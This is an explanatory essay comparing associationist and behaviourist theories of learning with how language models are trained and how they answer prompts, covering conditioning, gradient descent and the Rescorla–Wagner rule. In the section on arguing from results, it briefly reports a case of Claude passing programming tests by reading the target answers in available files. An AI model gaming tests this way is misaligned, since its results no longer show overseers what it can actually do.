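# Whether learned associations between stimulus and response explain language model behaviour

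## Conditioning, association and the training of language models

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT and similar assistants run on such models. Developers train a model by running it on enormous quantities of text and making many small corrections, rather than by writing rules for its answers, until it can respond to nearly anything a user types. An older account of behaviour in psychology holds that experience gradually forms links between cues and responses, so that when a cue returns, the response follows with no reasoning in between. Some writers think this account also explains language models. Judging whether it does requires knowing what psychologists meant by such links and what a language model does between receiving a text and answering it.

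### Association and conditioning

An association is a link, formed by experience, through which one item brings about another with no reasoning in between. Someone who has often heard "salt and pepper" will think of pepper on hearing "salt". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, which uses this example, traces the idea from the British philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries to the animal experiments of the twentieth.

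The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Association of Ideas* (1748), found only three principles that connect ideas: resemblance, closeness in time or place, and cause or effect. A picture turns our thoughts to the thing it depicts. Mentioning one room in a building leads to talk of the others, and thinking of a wound brings to mind the pain. Hume admitted that he could not prove the list complete.

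Ivan Pavlov, a Russian physiologist, found a way to measure association in experiments. *Conditioned Reflexes* (Pavlov, 1927) describes dogs whose salivary duct his team had surgically moved to the outside of the cheek or chin so that they could measure the flow of saliva. One dog had several times heard a metronome and immediately received food. When it later heard the metronome with no food in sight, it began to salivate after nine seconds and produced eleven drops within 45 seconds. Dogs salivate from birth when food is in their mouths, which Pavlov called an unconditioned reflex. The response to the metronome was a conditioned reflex because it depended on that dog's experience. Dogs also had to learn to salivate at the sight of food, since puppies that had drunk only milk did not salivate at bread or meat until they had eaten some on several occasions.

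In classical conditioning, one event comes to predict another. A cue has to come first to work as a signal, and the order of events mattered more than the number of pairings when Pavlov's colleague Krestovnikov tested both. Krestovnikov put acid in a dog's mouth and introduced the smell of vanillin five to ten seconds later. After 427 pairings, the smell still had no effect. With the order reversed, another smell began to produce saliva after only 20 pairings.

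Classical conditioning gives a new trigger to a response the animal already makes, such as a dog's salivation, so it has trouble explaining how an animal comes to do anything new. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike studied that problem by shutting hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat clawed a loop or pressed a lever. A cat would scratch and bite at everything in reach until it made the right movement by accident. One cat took 160 seconds to escape on its first attempt and 7 seconds on its twenty-fourth, with an uneven decline in between.

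Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, stated the principle behind such results as the law of effect. When satisfaction closely follows a response, the response becomes more firmly connected with the situation and so more likely when the situation recurs; discomfort weakens the connection. A companion law, the law of exercise, adds that the connection also grows stronger the more often the animal makes the response in that situation. To avoid guessing about feelings, Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to bring about. He applied the law of effect to speech as well. An adult says "say mama" to a babbling child and rewards the child when something like "mama" happens to come out. Thorndike held that the two laws account for all learning, including the cases that other people attribute to imitation or inference.

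B. F. Skinner, the most influential of the later behaviourists, gave the scheme its standard form. His 1953 textbook, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2014) has put online, gives the example of a pigeon that gets food for stretching its neck while a light is on and nothing for the same movement while the light is off. Eventually the pigeon stretches only when the light is on. Describing what it has learned requires three terms: the situation (the light), the response (the stretch) and the consequence (the food). Skinner called a consequence that makes a response more frequent a reinforcement, and learning through consequences is called operant conditioning. The light changes how probable the movement is, but does not force it in the way that food in the mouth forces salivation.

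Skinner thought that language fits the same pattern. When someone learns the multiplication table, "9 × 9" is the occasion on which a teacher, or a successful calculation, reinforces the response "81". He later extended this treatment to speech in general, which the linguist Noam Chomsky famously attacked. In a paper in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, Skinner complained that people took behaviourists to treat behaviour simply as response to stimuli, a view he called long out of date because it omits the consequences. The complaint still has some force, since people who liken language models to "stimulus and response" often leave out the consequences too.

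### Behaviourism and associationism

Behaviourism and associationism are easily confused, and the same people often held both. Behaviourism explains behaviour by the environment and the organism's history, without ultimately appealing to inner mental states. Associationism is a view about the links that experience produces and how much of learning or thought they can explain. Philosophers divide it further into claims about learning, thinking, the structure of the mind and its underlying machinery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* describes how behaviourism grew out of associationism. For Locke and Hume, associations led from experiences to ideas, both of which a person knows by introspection. Behaviourist psychologists kept the links but replaced experiences with physical stimuli and ideas with visible responses.

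Hume is therefore an associationist but not a behaviourist, because the associations he describes are between ideas in the mind. The same is true of more recent figures such as Jeffrey Elman and Paul Smolensky, who worked on connectionist networks, the simulated networks of simple units from which today's language models developed. Both accept that the system contains representations, or inner states that stand for something.

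It is harder to find a real person who held behaviourism without associationism. Skinner is a partial example. People usually describe Pavlov's dog as linking bell and food in its mind. Skinner replied, in an essay from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, that "it was Pavlov who associated them"; the dog only starts to salivate at the sound. He refused to place any link inside the animal, but his theory of learning still ties responses to situations, and most surveys count him as an associationist for that reason. Edward Tolman, also usually listed as a behaviourist, is a better example. He thought that a rat exploring a maze forms something like a map of it in its brain, while his rivals thought it learned only a series of connections between sights and turns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on associationism cites him as an approximate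 example of a non-associationist behaviourist.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle held that to talk about a person's beliefs is to talk about how that person tends to behave. His thesis concerns the meaning of the word "belief" and leaves open how the tendencies arise, so it is logically compatible with any theory of learning, including one based on association.

The difference between behaviourism and associationism affects what counts as evidence about language models. A behaviourist can explain an answer by the prompt (the text the user supplies) and the training history alone. An associationist who says that training has left links in the network is making a claim about its internal structure, which researchers can examine.

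### How a language model works

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes these systems as artificial neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. The wiring and the weights together determine what the network computes from a given input.

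A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with the prompt "To be or not to".

Suppose that each of the five words is one token. The model first replaces each token with a long list of numbers, called an embedding. At this stage the list for the final "to" is the same as it would be in any other text. In each layer of the network, a mechanism called attention then updates the lists. For every token, it calculates how relevant the other tokens are and mixes in information from them in proportion. In a model that generates text, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The list for the final "to" therefore takes in information from "To be or not", and after many layers it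 reflects the whole phrase.

The model uses that last list to compute a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Here "be" will have by far the highest probability, while "go", "worry" and thousands of others will have small ones. The program picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. Then it runs the model again on "To be or not to be", gets a comma or perhaps "that", and continues until the answer is complete.

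Attention lets distant words affect a model's prediction. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is". To do so, it has to use "keys" even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. The proportions in which attention mixes information are easy to confuse with the weights on the network's connections. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the model answers, but the model computes the proportions afresh for each text. This is one reason the same network can treat the same word very differently in two prompts.

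A language model's weights start out as more or less random numbers, and pretraining adjusts them into useful ones. The developers collect text and code from websites, books and other sources, often trillions of words. At each point in this material, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The loss measures the model's error, and it is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The training program then uses gradient descent, which calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. If the model gave "be" too low a probability after "To be or not to", the correction makes "be" more probable there. The correction changes weights that the model also uses for other texts, so what it learns from one sentence can alter how it continues another.

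Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Given a question, it may add more questions, as if completing an exam paper. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually begin with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case prompts with suitable answers. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now in answers that the developers have chosen.

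Developers then train the model on scores. The model writes answers, people rank them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make answers like the ones ranked highly more probable. Some scores come from a program that checks whether a sum is correct or whether software passes its tests. No one has to supply the ideal answer. The scorer only has to tell better answers from worse ones, as was true of the adults around Thorndike's babbling child.

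### Two questions about association

Training a language model resembles conditioning in two ways. In pretraining, the model learns which token tends to follow which text, somewhat as Pavlov's dogs learned that food followed the metronome. In training on scores, the consequences of an answer make similar answers more or less frequent, which is close to the wording of the law of effect. Both comparisons concern how training shapes the model and leave open what the trained model does when it receives a prompt.

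The same experience can produce an association or a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on associationism gives the example of a child whose father always makes dinner as soon as he comes home. The child may simply come to think of dinner when father arrives, or may come to believe that if father is home, dinner will come soon. Unlike the association, the belief can combine with other beliefs, so a child who hears that father will be late can infer that dinner will be late too.

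Millière and Buckner warn against a corresponding mistake about language models, which they call the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to argue that because pretraining minimises the error in predicting tokens, a model only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason. They object that this argument ignores post-training, and that it mistakes the objective a system was trained on for a full description of what the system does. The second objection is stronger here, because an associationist can answer the first by saying that training on scores is also conditioning. The same distinction between training and behaviour means that finding a trained model reasoning step by step would not by itself show that its training did more than strengthen and weaken connections.

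Two questions need separate answers: whether association describes how a language model is trained, and whether it describes what the trained model does with a prompt. The mathematics of the training procedure bears directly on the first, since it describes how the weights change. Evidence on the second has to come from the trained model's answers under controlled conditions and from the internal processing that produces them.

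## What an associative explanation claims

The claim that language models work by association may mean several things, some much easier to establish than others. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on associationism, Eric Mandelbaum and Raphaël Millière separate four theses, which concern learning, what the learner stores, how one thought leads to another, and the underlying machinery. A person can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

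### Four theses

As a theory of learning, associationism covers both classical and operant conditioning. Associationists expect learning to copy the regularities in experience without adding structure. Applied to a language model, this means that training teaches the model only which tokens follow which texts and which answers earn high scores.

According to the thesis about storage, the learner keeps a bond between two mental states. Activating one activates the other directly, without even an unconscious rule such as "when you think of salt, think of pepper". In a language model, the weights would hold a very large set of links from words and combinations of words to next tokens. The thesis about learning does not imply the thesis about storage, because a child whose father always makes dinner when he comes home can acquire either a link or a belief from the same evenings.

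The thesis about thinking holds that one thought leads to another because the two are associated, regardless of their logical form. In the encyclopedia's example, a person goes from "this coffee shop is cold" to "Russia should annex Idaho", perhaps because they associate Idaho with cold. Logical inference, by contrast, depends on form. Someone who believes that the match is off if it is raining, and then sees rain, can conclude that the match is off. The form of the two beliefs justifies this step, and any other pair with the same form would justify a similar one. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. On the associative thesis, each sentence of that reasoning appears because similar sentences followed one another in training, whether or not the step is valid.

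The thesis about machinery is nearly true by construction, because connectionist networks are the standard example of associative machinery and a language model is a connectionist network. But such a network can run a program that manipulates symbols by rules, and many opponents of associationism think the brain is an associative network running such a program. The fact that a model consists of weighted connections therefore does not show whether it reasons.

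### "Salt and pepper" and "birds fly"

The thought of salt brings pepper to mind, which is a pure case of association. If "birds" and "fly" were linked in the same way, the thought of birds would bring flying to mind. But a person who thinks that birds fly also attributes flying to birds, and what they think can be true or false. Philosophers call this kind of attribution predication. Association is a causal relation between two mental states, whereas predication concerns how things in the world are related.

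An association between "birds" and "fly" and the proposition that birds fly would both lead a model to complete "Birds can" with "fly". The two should lead to different behaviour on other prompts, because a proposition has implications and can be denied, unlike an association such as salt/pepper. "Birds fly" and "a wren is a bird" together imply that a wren flies, and "birds do not fly" contradicts "birds fly" even though it contains both words. A good test therefore changes the meaning of a prompt while keeping its words nearly the same.

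### The marks of an associative link

The strength of an associative link depends on how often its two ends have occurred together, an idea that the philosopher Jerry Fodor called bare-boned association. For a language model, this predicts that the model will produce a common continuation even when the prompt makes it wrong. For example, in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, Roitblat (2024) asked ChatGPT whether a kilogram of feathers or a pound of lead weighs more. The feathers do, because a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds, but ChatGPT replied that the two weigh the same. Roitblat then searched Google for the familiar riddle, which compares a pound of each, and found 4,750 results with the lead first and 1,240 with the feathers first. His own version had a single result, posted long after the developers had trained the model. He concluded that the question's resemblance to the riddle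 had controlled the answer.

Search counts are only a rough guide to training data, and one mistake by a 2024 chatbot is weak evidence about later models. Still, this is the right kind of case for testing an associative explanation, because frequency and meaning lead to different answers. Otherwise, a match with frequency would tell us little, since pretraining pushes every model towards probabilities that match how often tokens occur, whatever goes on inside it. Departures from raw frequency do not refute associationism either, because later versions such as the Rescorla–Wagner rule make learning depend on how far the outcome differs from what the learner expected.

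Associative links are also direct, and answers alone rarely test this. Suppose someone asks a model what language people speak in the country whose capital is Lima, and it answers "Spanish". It may have identified Peru first, or the word "Lima" may have been enough. Asking it to imagine that Lima is the capital of Brazil does not help much, because the word "Brazil" could by itself change the answer to "Portuguese". A better test is to find whatever inside the model stands for Peru and change it. If the link from "Lima" to "Spanish" is direct, the answer should stay the same.

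In principle, associations are symmetric, so salt should call up pepper as readily as pepper calls up salt. But people hear "salt and pepper" far more often than "pepper and salt", which strengthens one direction. Competing associations also matter. "Toucan" may call up green more quickly than "green" calls up toucan, because green is also linked to grass, tea and moss. Language models always learn to predict forwards, so we should not expect perfect symmetry from them. The associationist should predict that any imbalance depends on the word order and competing associations in the training text. If a model has often read a person's name followed by a description and never the reverse, it should struggle to supply the name from the description. A model that had stored the fact in a generally usable form should be able to supply either one from the other.

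Associations are specific to their content. Learning to label certain edges and textures "dog" teaches a network nothing about how to label cats, whereas a rule of logic applies in the same way to any subject. A model that relies on association should therefore do well with "All dogs are mammals, and Rex is a dog" and badly with "All blickets are daxes, and Rex is a blicket". A model that applies a rule should draw the conclusion about equally well in both.

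Finally, reasons do not alter an associative link. Offering someone $50,000 to stop associating salt with pepper will not work. A person who vomits after eating poisoned lutefisk, a Norwegian fish dish, will still feel sick at the smell after learning that the poison caused the illness. Only further associative learning weakens the link. One method is extinction, which presents the cue repeatedly without the outcome. Another is counterconditioning, which pairs something the learner likes with something unpleasant, or the reverse.

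Psychologists have applied this test to people. Many social psychologists treated implicit attitudes, the likes and dislikes that show up in indirect tests, as associations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes experiments in which participants read about a man who broke into a building and appeared to ransack it. Their bad impression of him reversed as soon as they learned he had gone in to save people from a fire. If the impression were an association, changing it through extinction or counterconditioning should have taken many exposures.

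The test needs some adjustment for language models. Their weights stay fixed while they answer, so no prompt can weaken a stored link, however good a reason it gives. The reason also reaches the model as words, which are themselves cues. Suppose a prompt says that a certain restaurant always serves salt with vinegar, and the model then completes "salt and" with "vinegar". The recent appearance of "vinegar" might explain that. A more informative test compares this prompt with one saying that the restaurant never serves salt with vinegar. Both prompts should make "vinegar" more likely if only the presence of the word matters, but they should have opposite effects if the meaning of the sentence matters.

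An associationist can reply that "never" has itself acquired an effect, since modern theories allow links that inhibit as well as activate. But "never" would have to suppress whichever word the sentence denies and leave the others alone, even in sentences new to the model, and a link that could do this would be hard to tell apart from a rule.

### Who claims what

Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, accepts the thesis about learning but rejects association as an account of the trained system. He emphasises that the same gradual procedure, gradient descent, trains systems for language, images and games, much as Thorndike expected his two laws to cover all learning.

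Developers needed ingenuity to fit such different problems to the procedure. To build an image generator, they add random noise to pictures and train a network to predict the noise. The network can then make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. In chess, the result arrives only after many moves, so the program learns to predict how promising each position is, using its own later estimates as targets. Rothschild thinks these successes have nearly defeated an old argument against associationism, that its mechanisms are too weak to learn anything like structured thought.

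He describes what such training produces as "not itself associationist". He also points out that the success of these systems depends on designs, such as attention, that go well beyond anything associationists had imagined. This may weaken his claim about learning too. If associative learning adds no structure of its own, a system that learns well only because of its built-in structure is at best partly associative. His case about the trained system is weaker, because it rests largely on the observation that models seem to be reasoning as they work, and whether they actually are is in dispute.

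Roitblat, by contrast, writes that trained language models "contain only the relationships between stimuli and responses", aggregated over many instances. Skinner thought that a person says "Mozart" on hearing a symphony because others have rewarded that response in the past. Roitblat gives the same explanation for a model that produces "Mozart" after a description of the symphony, with adjustments to the weights in place of rewards. He argues that, because we know how developers build these systems, it would take "extraordinary evidence" to show that the systems have any cognitive processes.

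In a later essay, *Language Models are not Intelligence Models*, Roitblat makes a more specific claim: "Each context-token association has to be learned independently." Taken literally, this is false, because each correction in training changes weights that the model uses for many other texts. Roitblat does allow some generalisation to similar contexts, so the question is how far it extends. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which researchers trained models only on text in which subjects and verbs were next to each other. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences where many words separated the two. Roitblat could count those sentences as similar to the training examples only if he meant similar in grammatical structure, which is more than he says a model can represent.

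The same essay argues that language models cannot represent truth because they represent tokens and contexts, not propositions. Only a proposition such as "The sky is purple" can be true or false, not a token such as "purple". This is the problem of predication again, and it would be a serious objection if Roitblat could show that nothing inside a model has the structure of a proposition. But he argues from a model's inputs and outputs, and a network that reads and writes only tokens could still build more complex structures in between.

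Roitblat compares models to behaviourism to criticise the models, but others make the comparison to defend behaviourism. Mehdi Bugallo argues in the journal *AI & Society* that cognitivism, which explains behaviour by mental processes, is wrong and that behaviourism is the framework that makes the new AI understandable. The Association for Behavior Analysis International has recommended the essay on its blog.

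Skinner's version, radical behaviourism, treats thoughts as behaviour that happens inside the body. A radical behaviourist can therefore redescribe a language model in the same terms. The prompt is a combination of discriminative stimuli, which are cues that signal when a response will be rewarded, like the light for Skinner's pigeon. The answer is overt behaviour, the activity in the layers between is covert behaviour, and the corrections in training correspond to the law of effect. A long answer is a chain in which each token helps to cue the next.

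*Do Large Language Models Vindicate Skinner's Approach to Language?* (2025) makes the narrower argument that the fluency of language models undermines Chomsky's position by showing that a learner can acquire language from experience and that reinforcement plays a crucial role. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky’s approach to language*, Piantadosi agrees that the models undermine Chomsky's case for innate language, but says they represent syntactic and semantic structure. Someone can therefore side with Skinner against Chomsky on how language is learned and still reject the associative account of what the learner acquires.

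Others borrow behaviourism's methods. Lanovaz (2022), in *Some Characteristics and Arguments in Favor of a Science of Machine Behavior*, proposes using the vocabulary and assumptions of behaviour analysis to study how machines affect their surroundings. Researchers could do much of that work without taking a view on what happens inside the machine.

### Arguing from training and arguing from results

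Roitblat infers what a model does from how developers train it, as in the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe. The claim that a model only predicts tokens can mean that all its outputs are tokens. This is true, but it doesn't explain how the model chooses them, just as the fact that a chess program outputs only moves doesn't explain how it chooses its moves. The claim can also mean that the model chooses tokens by word statistics alone. The training objective does not imply this, because a model can reduce its error in many ways, such as by adding to predict the digits after "123 + 456 =".

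Roitblat has a better argument about addition. He notes that larger language models get more of the digits right, whereas a person who added column by column and carried would make a different pattern of mistakes. He suggests that the larger models had simply memorised more examples. He may be right about these models, but his evidence is the errors that trained models make, so the argument does not depend on the premise about what developers trained them to do.

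Facts about a model's design and training can still be informative. Millière and Buckner mention mathematical proofs that networks of this design cannot solve certain problems without changes to the networks or how they run. Such a proof rules something out, unlike the mere fact that developers trained the model on prediction. Millière and Buckner also think it plausible that the training data limits what a model can represent.

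It is equally risky to infer from impressive answers that a model is doing more than association. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in a giant database of all possible exchanges. Language models differ from this machine because they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount, but new text could also come from filling in the gaps between familiar examples. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that superficial changes to a task can make a model's performance collapse, as one would expect if the model had been relying on familiarity.

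A system can also pass a test for reasons the test was not meant to measure. Roitblat compares two lawyers who pass the bar exam, one by studying law and the other by memorising the answers. He also cites a report that Anthropic's model Claude did well on certain programming tests because it read the target answers in the files available to it. He says that inferring intelligence from a passed test is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because even if every intelligent system would pass, a system that passes need not be intelligent.

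This is logically correct, but results can be evidence without being proof. If the associative account predicts that a model will fail at a task and the model succeeds, the account loses some support. It gains some support when a model answers a familiar riddle instead of the one in the prompt. Success at a task doesn't help decide between the two accounts if both predict it. Failures also need careful interpretation, since something else about the task may prevent a model from using an ability it has. Researchers can reduce these doubts by controlling what a model sees in training, as in the experiment on subjects and verbs, or by changing its internal activity and observing the effect on its answer.

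Roitblat's demand for extraordinary evidence therefore seems too strong. Developers know the training procedure and every arithmetic operation in the network, but they do not know in advance what process the trained weights will carry out, so the associative account of that process needs evidence as much as competing accounts do.

### What would count against behaviourism

Radical behaviourism is harder to test, because its supporters can redescribe almost any result in its terms. They can describe an original answer as a new combination of old responses, and an internal state as covert behaviour. If a model follows an abstract rule, they can say that training reinforced following the rule.

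Roitblat makes a related complaint about Skinner's claim that a person says "Dutch" in front of a painting because of past reinforcement. The person could have said "Rembrandt", and the only evidence that reinforcement favoured "Dutch" is that the person said it. Roitblat also uses a distinction that the psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl drew in 1948 between terms that only summarise measurements and terms that refer to things that exist independently of them. Electrical resistance cannot explain measurements of voltage and current because it is defined as their ratio, whereas electrons can explain them because they exist in their own right.

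If "association" means only that certain contexts reliably go with certain outputs, it summarises behaviour, much as electrical resistance summarises the relation between voltage and current. Roitblat's account risks the same problem. A language model is a stimulus-response mechanism in the sense that it turns contexts into outputs, but so is a pocket calculator. To distinguish one kind of processing from another, the claim has to include the defining features of an associative link, or something equally specific.

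Developers can keep the text and scores they used to train a language model, whereas nobody has a complete learning history for a human being. A behaviourist could use these records to predict which features of a prompt will control the answer, and how the model will respond to prompts unlike those in its training data. If these predictions regularly failed, and the behaviourist identified the relevant feature only after seeing the answer, that would count against the associative account.

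According to Foxall (2008), in *Intentional Behaviorism Revisited*, the defining feature of radical behaviourism is that it explains behaviour without propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is the case. Such an explanation can include mediating processes, so finding an internal state between prompt and answer would not refute it. Refuting it would take a case in which the best predictions depend on treating an internal state as something like a belief, with a particular content.

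Suppose researchers find a state in a model that seems to record that a shop closes at six, and they change the recorded time to eight. They then ask when a customer should leave home, whether a visit at seven makes sense and how long the evening shift lasts. If all the answers change to fit the new closing time, the researchers can predict the changes from what the state represents. A behaviourist could meet this challenge by deriving the same answers from the training history and the altered activity, without referring to what the state represents. Calling the state covert behaviour after seeing the answers would not be enough.

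## Prediction error as the rule of learning

By the late 1960s, experiments on rats had shown that animals do not always learn to associate a cue with an outcome when the two occur together, contrary to the simplest theory of conditioning. Leon Kamin taught rats that a light predicts a shock, then added a sound each time the light and shock came together. When he later played the sound alone, the rats did not react as if a shock were coming. Psychologists call this blocking, because what the rats already knew about the light blocked learning about the sound.

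Robert Rescorla found something similar in rats that heard a tone only when they were shocked. If they were also shocked without the tone, they came to fear the experimental room and learned nothing about the tone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on associationism treats both results as evidence that pairing two events is not enough for learning.

In 1972 Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that explains blocking by making learning depend on surprise. Training changes part of a language model by almost the same formula, which is the best reason to take the associative account of language models seriously.

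### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Each cue has an associative strength, a number for how strongly it predicts the outcome. On any trial, the learner's prediction is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. Each of those cues then changes as follows:

change in strength = learning rate × (outcome − summed prediction)

The part in brackets is the prediction error. In the simplest version, the outcome is 1 if the shock occurs and 0 otherwise. The learning rate depends on how noticeable the cue and the outcome are. *PALMS* (Fixman, Abati and colleagues, 2026), which presents a program for simulating theories of conditioning, identifies the summed prediction as the crucial innovation. Earlier rules, such as the one Clark Hull published in 1943, compared the outcome with the strength of one cue at a time.

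Suppose the learning rate is 0.3 and the light, cue A, starts with no strength. On the first trial the error is 1, so A rises to 0.3. On the second trial the error is 0.7, so A gains another 0.21 and reaches 0.51. Each trial removes 30% of the remaining error. After ten trials the error is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, and A's strength is about 0.972.

Now the sound, cue B, joins the light. B has no strength yet, so the summed prediction is still 0.972 and the error is still 0.028. On the first joint trial, A and B each gain 0.3 × 0.028, which is less than 0.01. Both keep rising until they have split the 0.028 equally, so B ends at about 0.014.

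In the control condition, the first ten trials use an unrelated cue. A and B therefore both start the joint trials with a strength of zero and an error of 1, and each ends with a strength of 0.5. B therefore learns about 2.8% as much in the blocking condition as in the control condition. This percentage is the same after any number of joint trials, because the error shrinks by the same proportion on each trial in both conditions. Under Hull's rule, B would instead have its own error of 1 and would learn as fast as if A were absent.

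Rescorla's result has a similar explanation. The room is also a cue, and it is present for every shock, including those without the tone. It therefore gains much of the predictive strength that the tone would otherwise have gained.

The rule also covers missing outcomes. If A appears without the shock, the outcome is 0, the error is negative and A loses strength. This is called extinction. If a shock follows A except when B is also present, B's strength falls below zero until it cancels A's, and B is then called an inhibitor.

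The rule does not explain some psychological results. An animal that has often heard a harmless tone is slower to learn later that the tone predicts a shock. According to the rule, the harmless trials should have changed nothing, since the animal expected no outcome and none occurred. Rival theories explain such results by letting attention change the learning rate. Nicholas Mackintosh held that animals attend most to the cues that have best predicted outcomes, while John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall held that they attend most to cues with uncertain consequences. Fixman and colleagues report experimental support for both theories.

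Scholars also disagree about whether learning from error still counts as association. Critics such as Jerry Fodor and Randy Gallistel argue that error correction gives up the simplicity that defined associationism, whereas its defenders see it as a refinement. The critics are right that the rule does more than record what occurred together. But it only adds strengths to make a prediction and uses subtraction to correct it. Neither step requires the animal to believe that the light causes the shock, so the rule still describes learning without reasoning.

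### The same error in a language model

In 1960, before psychologists had the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published a procedure for adjusting the connections of a simple network. *A learning perspective on the emergence of abstractions* (2020) describes the two rules as effectively identical. Both are cases of gradient descent. If the loss is half the square of the prediction error, slightly raising the strength of a cue that is present lowers the loss in proportion to the error, so gradient descent changes that strength by the learning rate times the error.

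A language model's final step, in which it scores every token in its vocabulary, resembles this simple network. The model computes the scores from a set of numbers that we can call features. For each score, it multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token.

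We can work out how training changes one of these weights. The logarithm of the actual token's probability equals that token's score minus the logarithm of the total. Suppose we raise some token's score by a tiny amount. If it is the actual next token, the score part rises by the same amount; otherwise it does not change. In either case, the logarithm of the total rises by that amount times the token's current probability. The net effect is proportional to the target minus the predicted probability, where the target is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for all the others. Since a weight affects the score in proportion to its feature, gradient descent gives:

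change in weight = learning rate × (target − predicted probability) × feature

Suppose the model gives "be" a probability of 0.6 and "go" 0.1 after "To be or not to". The next token is "be", so the errors are 0.4 for "be" and −0.1 for "go". If a feature has the value 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, its weight towards "be" rises by 0.08 and its weight towards "go" falls by 0.02. If the model had already given "be" a probability of 0.99, the weight towards "be" would have risen by only 0.002.

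This formula has the same form as the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with features in place of cues. All the features share one error, which depends on what they predict together. Training should therefore produce something like blocking, in which the model learns little about some features of a text when others already predict the next token well. Some researchers use this to explain why adding an instruction to fine-tuning examples can limit what a model learns from them.

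Language model training differs from the basic Rescorla–Wagner rule in several ways. The rule concerns a single outcome, whereas the probabilities of all the tokens must add up to 1, so making "be" more probable makes other tokens less probable. Developers also average the corrections over many pieces of text and usually rescale them before applying them. Training on scores needs a further term for how good the answer was. Despite these differences, if we hold the features fixed, a language model's output weights learn to predict the next token by an associative rule.

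### Where the match ends

However, training a language model also changes the features, because it changes the earlier layers that compute them from the text. In a conditioning experiment, by contrast, the psychologist decides what the cues are.

A learner that adds separate strengths for A and B cannot represent a pattern in which either one alone brings the outcome but both together do not. Two switches that control one stairway light can follow this pattern, with the light turning on if either is flipped but staying off if both are. To fit it, each strength would have to be 1, but the two would have to add up to 0.

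If the three kinds of trial are equally common, the total squared error is smallest when A and B each have a strength of one third. The learner then predicts the outcome most strongly, at two thirds, when A and B appear together, which is the one case where it never occurs. Adding a background cue such as the room does not help if the outcome is also absent when the room is presented alone, because an exact fit would need the room's strength to be zero, leaving only A and B to fit the other trials.

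One associationist reply, described by Fixman and colleagues, is Wagner and Rescorla's idea of a configural cue, an extra cue that is present only when A and B occur together. If A and B each have a strength of 1 and the configural cue has a strength of −2, the total for the pair is 0, as required. Pearce went further and proposed that animals associate outcomes with whole configurations, and respond to a new configuration according to how similar it is to familiar ones.

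Both ideas can explain the pattern, but the theorist has to specify the combinations. Twenty cues can form more than a million combinations of two or more. Without some way of choosing among them, a theory that allows them all can fit almost any result.

A network with a hidden layer, a layer of units between input and output, can compute the combination of cues itself. Each input is 1 when its cue is present and 0 when it is absent. One hidden unit adds A and B. A second adds them, subtracts 1 and gives 0 if the result is negative, so it is active only when both cues are present. The output is the first unit's value minus twice the second's. This gives 1 for A alone, 1 for B alone, 0 for both and 0 for neither.

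The unit for both cues plays the part of Wagner and Rescorla's configural cue, and training can produce it. The correction to a connection from an input to an active hidden unit is:

change in weight = learning rate × error × weight from hidden unit to output × input

The output error is the same as before, but it now passes back through the network. Suppose the hidden unit for both cues has a negative connection to the output, and the network wrongly predicts the outcome when A and B occur together. The error and the outgoing connection are both negative, so their product is positive and the correction strengthens the connections from A and B to that unit. The unit then becomes more active for the pair, which lowers the wrong prediction. A very small network can get stuck before it reaches a solution, but the procedure can find one without a list of combinations.

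An associationist about learning can accept all this, because prediction error still drives every change. But training also creates new features for the links to connect, so it does more than strengthen and weaken links between items the learner already had.

Blocking also becomes harder to predict. If two cues activate some of the same hidden units, training on the first can change the model's response to the second before the second cue has appeared.

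The output formula also does not specify what a feature represents. A feature that favours "be" might indicate only that the last word was "to", or that the text quotes *Hamlet*. Training changes the output weight by the same formula in both cases. The mathematics therefore supports the associationist account of how the output weights are learned, but it does not show whether the trained model reaches its answers by association.

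### Associations formed within a prompt

A model can learn new associations from a prompt even though its weights stay fixed. If the prompt lists invented names with telephone numbers, the model can supply the right number when a name appears again. It must hold these associations in its activations. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, asks whether this kind of learning follows the rules of conditioning.

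In ordinary attention, the model computes a key and a value for each token and keeps them all. The value is the information the token passes on. The model compares a new token's query with the keys to set the proportions in which it mixes the values. Researchers call this softmax attention, after the function that turns the matches into proportions.

Linear attention uses less memory than standard attention because it combines all the keys and values in one table of fixed size, which later queries read. In the plain version, the model adds every new key-value pair in full, regardless of what the table already contains. This is learning by contiguity, in which things that occur together become linked.

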